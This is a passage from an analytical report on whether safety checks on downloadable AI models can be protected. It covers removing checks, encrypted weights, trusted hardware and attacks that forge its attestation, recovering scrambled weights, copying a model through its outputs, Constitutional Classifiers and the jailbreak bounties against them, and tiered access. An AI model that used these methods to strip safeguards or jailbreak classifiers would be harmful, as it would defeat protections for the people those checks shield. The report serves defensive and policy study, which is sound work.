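However, the number of applications using these models began to grow before the new tool appeared. 10a Labs counted about 30 new ones a month on GitHub in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as a registry that makes models easy to install was maturing. That registry appeared in the documentation of 43% of the 1,643 applications 10a Labs found, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appeared in 14%. This suggests that easy installation mattered more than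 a large supply of altered models. Some applications offer the models through the messaging service Telegram, so users don't have to install them.

10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These figures are uncertain because a language model did all the study's sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The totals also count repositories, the separate pages where people publish files, so two entries may contain the same model.

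The study covers refusals trained into the weights, not external filters and classifiers. Copies that lack a separate check should be even easier to make, because the animation model's original file works without the check and nobody has to alter its weights. Someone who converts the base model to a more convenient format might even lose the check by accident if they copied only the weights.

Removing a separate check also has a more complete effect than altering a model, because it removes all the check's refusals and leaves only the restrictions in the base model. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which found that altered language models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and still refused or failed in the rest.

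Hosting companies can take down altered copies, but it isn't clear how much this helps. 10a Labs argues that removing an original barely reduces its availability, because copies survive under other accounts and on other sites. This is plausible, but 10a Labs infers it mainly from the number of copies and didn't measure how many people could still find a model after a takedown. Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic, describing takedowns as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. The two views are compatible if most casual users look in only one or two places. A few accounts produce most of the copies, which gives hosting companies an obvious place to act. One of the three largest accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data.

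### Whether hiding the design buys time

Rando and colleagues appeal to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that the security of a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. A good cipher achieves this by relying only on a secret key, which its users can change. An ordinary acceptability check on a user's computer has no such key, because the machine must hold everything the check needs to run. The principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on hiding the design, but it doesn't show that hiding it is useless.

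The Photoshop banknote detector is the best example in favor of secrecy. Its method was still not public two years after Adobe acknowledged the detector, although Murdoch had found clues by studying it from outside. Other secrets were exposed much sooner. Rando and colleagues published Stable Diffusion's hidden concepts less than two months after the public release. NeuralHash stayed secret for about two weeks after Apple announced its purpose, and Sun and colleagues extracted some AI models from phones in under an hour.

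Part of the difference may be how many people wanted to know. Suppose N people try to remove a check, and each has a probability p of succeeding and publishing the result in any given month. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one has succeeded after m months is

> 1 − (1 − p)^(N·m)

If each person trying to remove the check has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding in any month, the probability that at least one of 10 people succeeds is 1% after a month and 11% after a year. With 1,000 people trying, it is 63% after a month and close to 100% after a year. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent because people share what they learn, which would probably make removal quicker. But the calculation shows why secrecy might protect an obscure program for years and a popular one for only weeks.

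Hiding the concepts that Stable Diffusion's filter checked for did not protect the filter from removal, because anyone could read the code that called it. Compiling a program hides the check's criteria and also makes the check harder to find and remove. Delaying removal by a few months could be worthwhile to the animation developer, for instance if more people are learning to recognise faked videos or if a better check is nearly ready. The delay is worth less if the program will stay in use for many years, because people can keep using a removal method once it is published.

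Secrecy also causes problems from the day of release. Outside researchers find fewer mistakes, and companies that build on the program may rely on the check to catch things it was never meant to catch. But much of what Rando and colleagues ask for doesn't require publishing the code. The animation developer could release a compiled program with the written definition of the refused class, the measured error rates and an address for reporting mistakes. Studios would then know that the check covers photographs but not lifelike paintings, and this information would be of little help to someone trying to remove it.

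Whether to publish a list of known failures is harder to decide. A studio would benefit from knowing that the check misses faces in profile, but so would a curious user with a photograph of a stranger taken from the side. If the code is open, publishing the list probably does little harm, because removing the check is about as easy as looking for a photograph that gets past it. With a compiled program, the curious user can't remove the check, and the list might be enough to get past it. The developer could still publish the miss rate for profiles and withhold the particular photographs that got through, although even the rate would suggest what to try.

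## Can the check be tied to the model so that removing it breaks the model?

Users can remove the check because the base model works without it. The animation developer would prefer a program that stops working if someone removes the check. Such a program has to compute f(x) on the user's machine for every accepted picture x without ever holding f in a form that runs alone. If a runnable copy of f exists on the machine even briefly, the user can save it and run it without the wrapper.

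### Encrypting the weights

The developer could ship the base model's weights encrypted and have the wrapper decrypt them only after the check accepts a picture. A copy of the encrypted file would then be useless on its own. But a processor can't do ordinary arithmetic with encrypted weights, so the wrapper has to decrypt them before it can make a video. If the check accepts an oil portrait, the decrypted weights stay in the computer's memory for the minutes the video takes, and the same weights would animate a photograph. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe this exposure on rented machines, where the operating system, or anyone with physical access, can read the weights while the model runs. On a home computer, the user controls both the operating system and the hardware.

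Making the key depend on the check doesn't fix this. Suppose the wrapper calculates the key from the check's own weights, so that any change to the check gives a wrong key and a useless model. A user can still leave the check unchanged and submit one picture it accepts, such as a painting, which unlocks the model's weights. Encrypted models leaked from phone apps for the same reason, since each app had to decrypt its model on the phone.

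Homomorphic encryption avoids the decryption step by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. However, the finished video is also encrypted, and the key that decrypts it would also decrypt the weights, so the developer would have to keep the key and decrypt every video on a server. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) rules out this and similar methods for phones and other small devices, because these methods either need too much computation or make the model much less accurate.

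### Running the wrapper in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that runs code and holds data the machine's owner is not meant to read. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never has, so the model's weights can be used without being readable from outside.

The developer also needs to know that the program inside the TEE is the real wrapper, with the check still in it. Remote attestation, which Sakurai (2026) describes in *TEE Anchor*, lets the developer verify this. The user's computer loads the wrapper into the TEE, and the processor computes a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone changes the loaded software. The processor signs the measurement with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret inside the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate.

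The developer's server then verifies the signature and compares the measurement with that of the genuine wrapper. If they match, the server sends the key for the weights over a channel that only the program inside the TEE can read. If the user has deleted the check or raised its threshold, the measurements differ and the server doesn't send the key, so the weights stay encrypted and the model can't run. This works only if the measurement covers the check's weights and threshold as well as the code that calls it.

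For years the main obstacle was speed. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 50 times when a whole model runs in a TEE. Secure memory was also scarce. *NNSplitter* (2023), a paper on protecting models on phones, puts the amount available to an app at about 10 MB, while a model with a billion weights needs 1,000 MB even at one byte per weight.

Newer hardware extends the protection to the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a model's calculations. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that the protection reduced throughput, the amount of work done per second, by 4% to 8% when they ran language models on NVIDIA's H100. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 by running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off.

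| What ran in the protected hardware | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Whole model, older TEEs (cited by Zhang and colleagues) | Up to 50 times slower |
| Language models on an H100 (Chrapek and Copik) | 4–8% |
| Language models on B200s, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1–3% |
| Language models on B200s, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 30–40% |
| Training on eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% |

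The protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but encrypting the traffic to the GPU and between GPUs takes time. In one test, each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. An artificial workload with about 181 commands per step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on, but only 1.04 times as long when the researchers bundled the commands into one. An animation model that does a lot of arithmetic per command might therefore lose little speed.

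Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but Chrapek and Copik, at ETH Zurich, also found a modest slowdown on an older GPU. Neither speed figure shows that the weights are safe. Asad and Grunseid state that they assumed the system was secure and measured only the slowdown. Outsiders also have trouble checking its security, because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and highly complex, as IBM Research notes in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

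### When the user owns the machine

Cloud customers often use TEEs to protect their data from the company that operates the machine. That company has a reputation to lose and keeps its computers in a guarded building. The animation developer instead wants to protect the weights from the user, who may have the computer at home.

Physical access to a server can let an attacker forge its attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built equipment that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports about software running with no protection at all. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs outside the TEE.

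In the animation developer's case, a false report could lead the server to send the decryption key to an ordinary program. The developer could later stop sending keys to that chip, but this wouldn't recall the weights or any copies the user had shared.

The weakness comes from how server processors encrypt their memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. An older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption on every write, which prevented this. Chuang and colleagues explain that the change was part of an effort to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large models need that capacity, so they have to run on the hardware with the weaker encryption. Fixing the weakness requires new hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

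Intel and AMD don't promise that their TEEs will withstand physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes an attestation system for large generative models, also excludes these attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this hardware is supposed to protect against physical access. The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server and trusts the data centre's physical security, but not for the animation developer, because the person with the strongest reason to attack has physical access to the hardware.

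Guarding the machine doesn't remove every risk either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Attestation depends on secrets of this kind.

Sakurai proposes that attestation show who manages a machine as well as what it runs. An organisation that manages a set of machines would issue a certificate for each processor, tied to that processor's unique identifier. A developer could then release keys only to processors in data centres that it trusts. The extra verification takes a few milliseconds, and a certificate can't be reused on another machine because the identifiers wouldn't match. But Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, so the scheme deliberately excludes the illustrator's own computer. The illustrator would have to rent a machine in an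 approved data centre.

### Splitting the model

Most home computers couldn't run the whole model in protected hardware. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mature GPU protection is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server chips. Researchers have therefore tried keeping a small part of a model in a TEE on the main processor and running the rest on an ordinary GPU. The animation developer could put the check in the TEE together with a piece of the base model, hoping that the exposed remainder would be useless without that piece.

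Zhang and colleagues reviewed designs of this kind from 2018 to 2023, sorted ten of them into five groups, and tested one from each group on classifiers. One design protected the last layer, another the first four layers, and a third the 1% of weights with the largest values. The researchers used the exposed parts to build copies of each model, which were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made without seeing the weights. Exposing the entire model raised this only to 4.24 times, so protecting part of it had removed little of the attacker's advantage.

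This is mostly because developers typically fine-tune a public model on private data before choosing which part to protect. By then, fine-tuning has spread the private information through all the weights. An attacker who has the same public model can use its weights in place of the protected part.

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, separates the private parts from the public ones before training instead of after. It leaves the public model unchanged, trains small private pieces that attach to it, and puts them all in the trusted execution environment (TEE). In their tests, this was as secure as protecting the whole model and needed less than a tenth of the extra computation of other designs.

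TEESlice would help the animation developer only if the restricted skill were in the private pieces. If the public model could already animate a photographed face, and the private pieces just made the result smoother, users could do without them.

### Weights that need a key

Another way to divide the work is to give the ordinary GPU all the weights, but scrambled so that they produce wrong results without a secret key. The key can be small enough to keep in a TEE. For example, *NNSplitter* scrambles as few weights as possible so that the TEE has little to store.

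ArrowCloak, a method published in 2025, scrambles every vector in a layer's weights. Earlier methods had multiplied each vector by a secret number and shuffled the order. Neither step changes a vector's direction, so attackers could match the scrambled vectors with those of the public model from which the developer had started. ArrowCloak therefore also adds a multiple of a secret vector v to each weight vector wᵢ:

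> scrambled wᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from vector to vector and are also secret. For an input x, the GPU returns pᵢ(x·wᵢ) + qᵢ(x·v), where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The TEE calculates x·v, subtracts the second term and divides by pᵢ. If x·wᵢ is 5, x·v is 4, pᵢ is 2 and qᵢ is 3, the GPU returns 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22, and the TEE recovers (22 − 12)/2 = 5. This takes little computation because the TEE calculates x·v only once for the whole layer.

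A wrapper could use this to tie the check to the model. The TEE would run the check first and correct the GPU's results only for accepted pictures.

However, the same v goes into every vector in a layer, so the scrambled vectors share a pattern even though each looks random by itself. Liu and colleagues used this pattern to recover models from the scrambled weights and the public starting model, without the key or any queries to the protected model. Their reconstructed classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'.

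They also tried to fix the method by adding more secret vectors. On a task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the reconstruction agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs with 64 secret vectors, but on only 48.05%, about chance level, with 512. However, in a layer of 768 by 768 weights, a common size in the language model they tested, correcting for 512 secret vectors takes about 786,000 multiplications per input vector. The layer itself takes only about 590,000, so the TEE would do less work by running the original calculation.

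ArrowCloak's designers based their security argument on Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For the argument to work, they had to show that anyone who can unscramble the weights could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they rewrote their own problem to resemble Learning with Errors, which doesn't rule out an easier way to unscramble the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that this gap alone didn't prove the method weak, but they then found an easier way to recover the weights.

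The attack needs the public starting model, so it doesn't apply in this form to a model that a developer trained from scratch. Training from scratch is an expensive way to avoid one attack, and it may not help against others.

A key can also be part of the input. One classifier in the earlier work on non-transferable learning was meant to work only on pictures with a special mark. If the animation model needed such a mark, the wrapper would have to add it to every accepted picture, and a user could look for it there. This protection depends on how well the key is hidden, so the developer would again need protected hardware.

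The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers two related ideas, encrypting a model's weights and managing the keys on the GPU, so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption. Concordia AI and Z.AI judge both ideas promising in concept but not yet demonstrated at the scale of frontier models. Asad and Grunseid's tests, which included a model with 397 billion weights, provide a partial demonstration. They show that protected hardware can run very large models quickly, but not that it can stop a determined owner of the machine from getting the weights.

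Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more hopeful about hardware. He proposes TEEs and attestation built into chips as safeguards for open-weight models, along with limits on how much computing power an unattested program may use. Those limits are meant to address the fact that a TEE alone can't stop decrypted weights from running on ordinary chips. But most chips that can run the model would need to have the limits built in, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware would complicate the transition. He also argues that no single mechanism would be enough.

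### Obfuscating the program

Program obfuscation would need no special hardware. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. The strongest definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anyone who has the rewritten program cannot efficiently learn anything more from it than they could by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. If the developer could obfuscate the wrapper this way, giving it to users would reveal no more about f than answering their requests from a server.

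In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. A simplified version of their proof uses a program P that contains two long random numbers, a and b. Given a number, P returns b if the number equals a, and 0 otherwise. Given another program, P runs it on a and returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only submit inputs to P has practically no chance of guessing a or b, so P appears to always return 0. Someone who has the code can give P to itself as input. P then runs that copy on a, gets b and returns 1, so having the code reveals something that submitting inputs alone does not. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has rewritten the code, because the rewritten code still does the same thing.

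The animation wrapper is nothing like P. The theorem shows that no general method can obfuscate every program to this standard, but it leaves open whether many ordinary programs can be obfuscated this well.

Barak and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart in a reasonable amount of time. One method, far too slow to be practical, is to go through all possible programs in a fixed order and release the first one that does the same thing as the original. Equivalent programs then turn into the same program, which can't reveal which of them the developer started with. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve the goal efficiently, in the theoretical sense,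 from assumptions that cryptographers take seriously.

This would protect the wrapper w if there is a program w′ of the same size that produces exactly the same videos and refusals, but from which nobody could extract a way to animate photographs of real people. If somebody had a method for extracting one from the obfuscated w, it would fail on the obfuscated w′. Trying it on both would then distinguish the two programs, which the obfuscation rules out. So the method can't exist, and the obfuscated w is as safe as w′.

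A small enough w′ may not exist. A table listing the right output for every possible picture would qualify, but it would be far too large for the developer to match its size by padding w with useless instructions. Any program small enough to run may need a general skill of animating faces to handle all the paintings, and that skill may be easy to adapt to photographs however the program is written. In that case, indistinguishability obfuscation would give the developer no useful guarantee.

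Known constructions for tying the check to the model need far too much computation for a neural network that makes videos, so no developer could currently release one protected this way.

### Copying the model through its answers

Even a perfect version of any of these methods would let the user collect the model's outputs. Somebody who never sees the weights can submit thousands of permitted pictures, save the resulting videos and use them to train another model that produces similar videos without the check.

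Protected hardware isn't meant to prevent someone from copying a model using its answers. Zhang and colleagues treat a model that runs entirely in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and returns only its answers, as the best protection available. They describe copying from answers as inaccurate and say it typically takes tens of thousands of queries. In their experiments, copies made with the whole model exposed were 4.24 times as accurate as copies made from answers alone. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the copies made from answers alone were probably right less than a quarter of the time.

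That figure is encouraging for the developer, but the conditions were hard for the copier. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of training examples, and each answer was a single label, such as "cat". The animation program returns far more information per query. A five-second video with 24 frames a second, at 512 by 512 pixels, contains about 94 million colour values, although neighbouring frames are largely the same. A copier could also make many more queries. If each video takes two minutes, one computer can produce 30,000 in about 42 days, and the developer wouldn't know unless the protected program kept count.

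The developer's main concern is whether such a copy would also animate photographs of real people. The copy is trained on the base model's answers, minus those in the refused class that the check catches. That makes it much like a model trained on filtered data, so the earlier experiments on filtering and on unfamiliar kinds of input are a rough guide. In those experiments, some classifiers did well on a kind of picture they had never been trained on, while the protein models learned only part of the excluded skill.

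A copy is most likely to work on the refused class when both classes need the same skill, as painted and photographed faces probably do. Lifelike portraits and waxworks would also teach the copy about skin and light. The copier could start from a public image model that has learned what photographs look like, so the copy would mainly have to learn movement. Every photograph the check misses also adds a video from the refused class to the copy's training data.

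The developer is better off when answering the refused questions requires facts that the accepted answers don't contain. If a biology model refuses every question about toxins, a copy trained on its answers about photosynthesis won't learn how a particular toxin works. The copy might still become good at reasoning about biology, and a user could then supply the missing facts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models.

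For photographs of faces, the user may not need the animation program's videos. Anybody with the skill and computing power to train a copy could train on ordinary footage of people talking, which is plentiful and directly shows the kind of input the program refuses. Copying the program is worthwhile only if training on its videos works better than training on real footage, or greatly reduces the amount of real footage needed.

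## What changes when the check stays on the developer's server?

If the animation developer kept the program on its own server, it would not need protected hardware or scrambled weights. Users would upload a picture to a website, the wrapper would run on the server, and the website would return a video or a refusal. The check would miss as many first attempts as before, but nobody outside the company could delete it.

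Hosting also lets the developer see what people try. Suppose a user uploads 60 photographs of the same woman in one evening, and the check refuses the first 59 but passes the last. The developer can see the 59 refusals logged under one account, and can then cap the number of uploads, close the account and look at the sixtieth photograph to find out why it passed. If the woman was in profile, the developer can retrain the check on profiles and update it for everybody at once.

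A patient user can spread attempts to get past the check over several accounts, and a log helps only if a person or program reads it. Outsiders can also partly work out how a hosted check operates from its behaviour, as Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) did in *Exposing the Guardrails* with the filters on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented hosted check is meant to stop Claude, Anthropic's language model, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude's safety training already makes it decline many requests for such help, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. A novice needs help with many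 steps to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted categories, such as high-school chemistry, and refused ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless queries to reduce false refusals. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

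Two language models are fine-tuned on this data. One checks whether the prompt is acceptable. The other is an output filter that estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. Because the filter runs during generation, users can still read the text while Claude writes it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to release.

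The input check seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful answers. The safety-trained model alone answered about 14% of a sample of the attackers' prompts harmfully. Adding the input check cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. One reported attack at first looked like a complete success, but the filter had detected it, and a fault in the surrounding program had then let through up to 128 more tokens.

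Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. They tested it on machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, and the results were much better than those for Claude alone:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
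| Computing cost | baseline | 23.7% higher |

The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. Refusals rose by about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is not statistically significant, although the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited the public to break it. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

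A success rate of 4.4% on prepared prompts was therefore a poor guide to what a few hundred determined people could do in a week. Anthropic points out that participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so in that respect the demonstration was more like an attack on a downloaded check than on a hosted one. On a live service, it could have spent those five days investigating accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retraining the classifiers on what it found. That might have prevented the final successes, but Anthropic didn't test it in the demonstration.

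### Reading the model's internal state

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had exposed a weakness in the earlier design, in which the first classifier judged only the question and the second judged only the answer. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or get a disguised answer that made sense only when read with the question. Attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer can also make the model worse at the task. Two of them, with disguises that didn't depend on the question, cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

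The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing. To avoid most of that increase, they put a small classifier in front and sent only the suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable from the small classifier because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

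The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reads Claude's own activations. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe calculates a score

> zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where W and b are learned numbers. The model has to compute ψₜ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

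Each training label applies to a whole exchange. If a conversation opens with a greeting and turns harmful later, treating every token as harmful would train the probe to score greetings as harmful. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, and weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ). If the average is −3 at the greeting and 2 at the harmful passage, an error at the passage counts e⁵ (about 148) times as much as one at the greeting. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a large weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

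Combining the probe with the separate classifier helped more than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes. For suspicious exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's.

The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" means a single attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

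| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is very large, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts of weaknesses are small. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, the last would account for at most one of their combined 14 weaknesses about 15% of the time. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours. They found none for the two-stage design either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

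Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a different sample. The rebuilt version of the original pair had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has also added classifiers that read activations (probes), starting with GPT-5.6. Hosting matters as much for probes as for other checks, since anyone who can run the model independently can leave the probe out.

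### A different threshold for verified users

The downloaded animation check refuses a film-maker who has an actor's signed consent, because it has no information except the picture. On a server, the developer can attach verified facts to an account and let the threshold depend on them. If u stands for those facts, the rule becomes

> w(x, u) = f(x), if c(x) < t(u)
>
> w(x, u) = a refusal, if c(x) ≥ t(u)

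A studio that has filed consent forms might get a threshold of 0.95, while an anonymous visitor gets 0.5.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, makes the general case for verifying who users are. A question about the surface proteins of a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack, and the text may not show which. Users can also invent a respectable reason for asking, but a confirmed job at a research institute is harder to fake.

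In the proposed system, a classifier sorts the model's answers into risk categories, and a second step checks whether the user may receive answers in that category. Most content would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, users would need an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. When an unverified user's request would clearly lead to an answer in one of these fields, the system would refuse and explain which credential is missing. In borderline cases it would continue but keep fuller logs for later review. It would refuse clearly harmful requests from all users, including verified ones.

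This makes classification easier, since recognising advanced virology doesn't require guessing the user's motives. It could also stop an unverified user from assembling a dangerous answer out of harmless-looking parts, if each part still counts as advanced virology. Some parts may look like ordinary school biology, though, so Wybitul overstates the case in writing that it would prevent such attacks. Wybitul reports no experiments and acknowledges problems with privacy, false refusals and unequal access. For example, a legitimate self-taught security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them.

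OpenAI runs a tiered system of this kind for cybersecurity. Defenders needed one because many were getting high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved users. Daybreak Blue removes the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to refuse less. Applicants go through identity checks and accept monitoring and limits on use. Since September 2026, individual account holders have also needed a hardware security key, which makes a verified account harder to steal.

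OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as developing a chain of exploits. The ordinary service completed 1.5%, Daybreak Blue 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the separate check made almost no difference on these requests because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Only retraining the weights made the model complete most of them. These requests were unusually sensitive, so the figures are weak evidence of how Blue handles the code review and malware analysis that OpenAI recommends it for.

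OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews code and writes patches, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack on a flaw (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI planned to allow advanced work for a small group of testers first and for Daybreak Blue users later.

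Tiers can also make access stricter. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this adjustable refusal boundary into the model, so part of t(u) is in the weights and not in a separate check. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production classifiers, so they don't measure how much those classifiers add. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

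### What hosting costs

When the check stays on the developer's server, users have to send their pictures there. An illustrator without a reliable internet connection can't use the animation website, and a studio may have promised to keep an unreleased film's characters off other companies' computers. The log used to identify a fraudster may also contain everybody else's pictures, and if users must verify their identity to get more access, those pictures are linked to their real names.

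Users also come to depend on the provider, which may raise its prices or close. The provider can fix the check overnight, but this can disrupt users' work, since a waxwork that passed on Monday may be refused on Tuesday, halfway through a project. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so the teams rely less on a few companies. Communities can also fine-tune such models for languages that a commercial provider neglects.

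Independent researchers also lose a great deal. They can send requests to a hosted system and count refusals, but some research on how models work requires the weights. Almost all the measurements of Constitutional Classifiers and Astra in this report come from the companies that built them, even where outsiders carried out the attacks. If the weights were released, other researchers could at least repeat the tests of the model, and if the classifiers were released too, they could test the complete system.

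Hosting a model doesn't rule out tampering. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and according to the framework, this can override safety training. A separate check on the provider's server would still run after fine-tuning, which is an advantage over relying on the model's own refusals.

### GLM-5.3 and staged release

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model, because its capabilities could help both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave customers access through a hosted API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations for release.

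The order matters because only the last step can't be undone. If the partners find the model too dangerous, the developer can stop. If they find a gap in its refusals, the developer can retrain it before anyone has a permanent copy. The partners may also have time to fix flaws in software that the model could help others attack.

Once the weights are public, a hosted check still covers people who use the developer's service, and the developer can still update it. Anyone it refuses can run the weights without it or find another company that does. According to the framework, safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after the weights are released, and users can often remove it by fine-tuning. Most use then happens where the developer can't monitor it, close an account or set stricter limits for a suspicious customer. Misuse of the hosted version may still offer clues about what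 people are doing with downloaded copies.

Few people can afford the hardware to run or fine-tune the largest language models alone, which provides some protection. The animation program lacks this protection because it runs on a home computer. Its developer could start with a few vetted studios, then open the website and finally publish the weights. The early stages would probably reveal the problem with profiles and let the developer fix it. But once the weights were published, anyone the website had refused could animate the same photograph at home.

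## Is a check that can be removed still worth shipping?

An animation developer who publishes a model's weights can still include a check in the download, knowing that some users will remove it. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI favour doing so, arguing that even a removable guard model prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives other developers a starting point for their own safeguards. They cite a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute for this, but give no figures for any of these benefits.

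### What the check can still prevent

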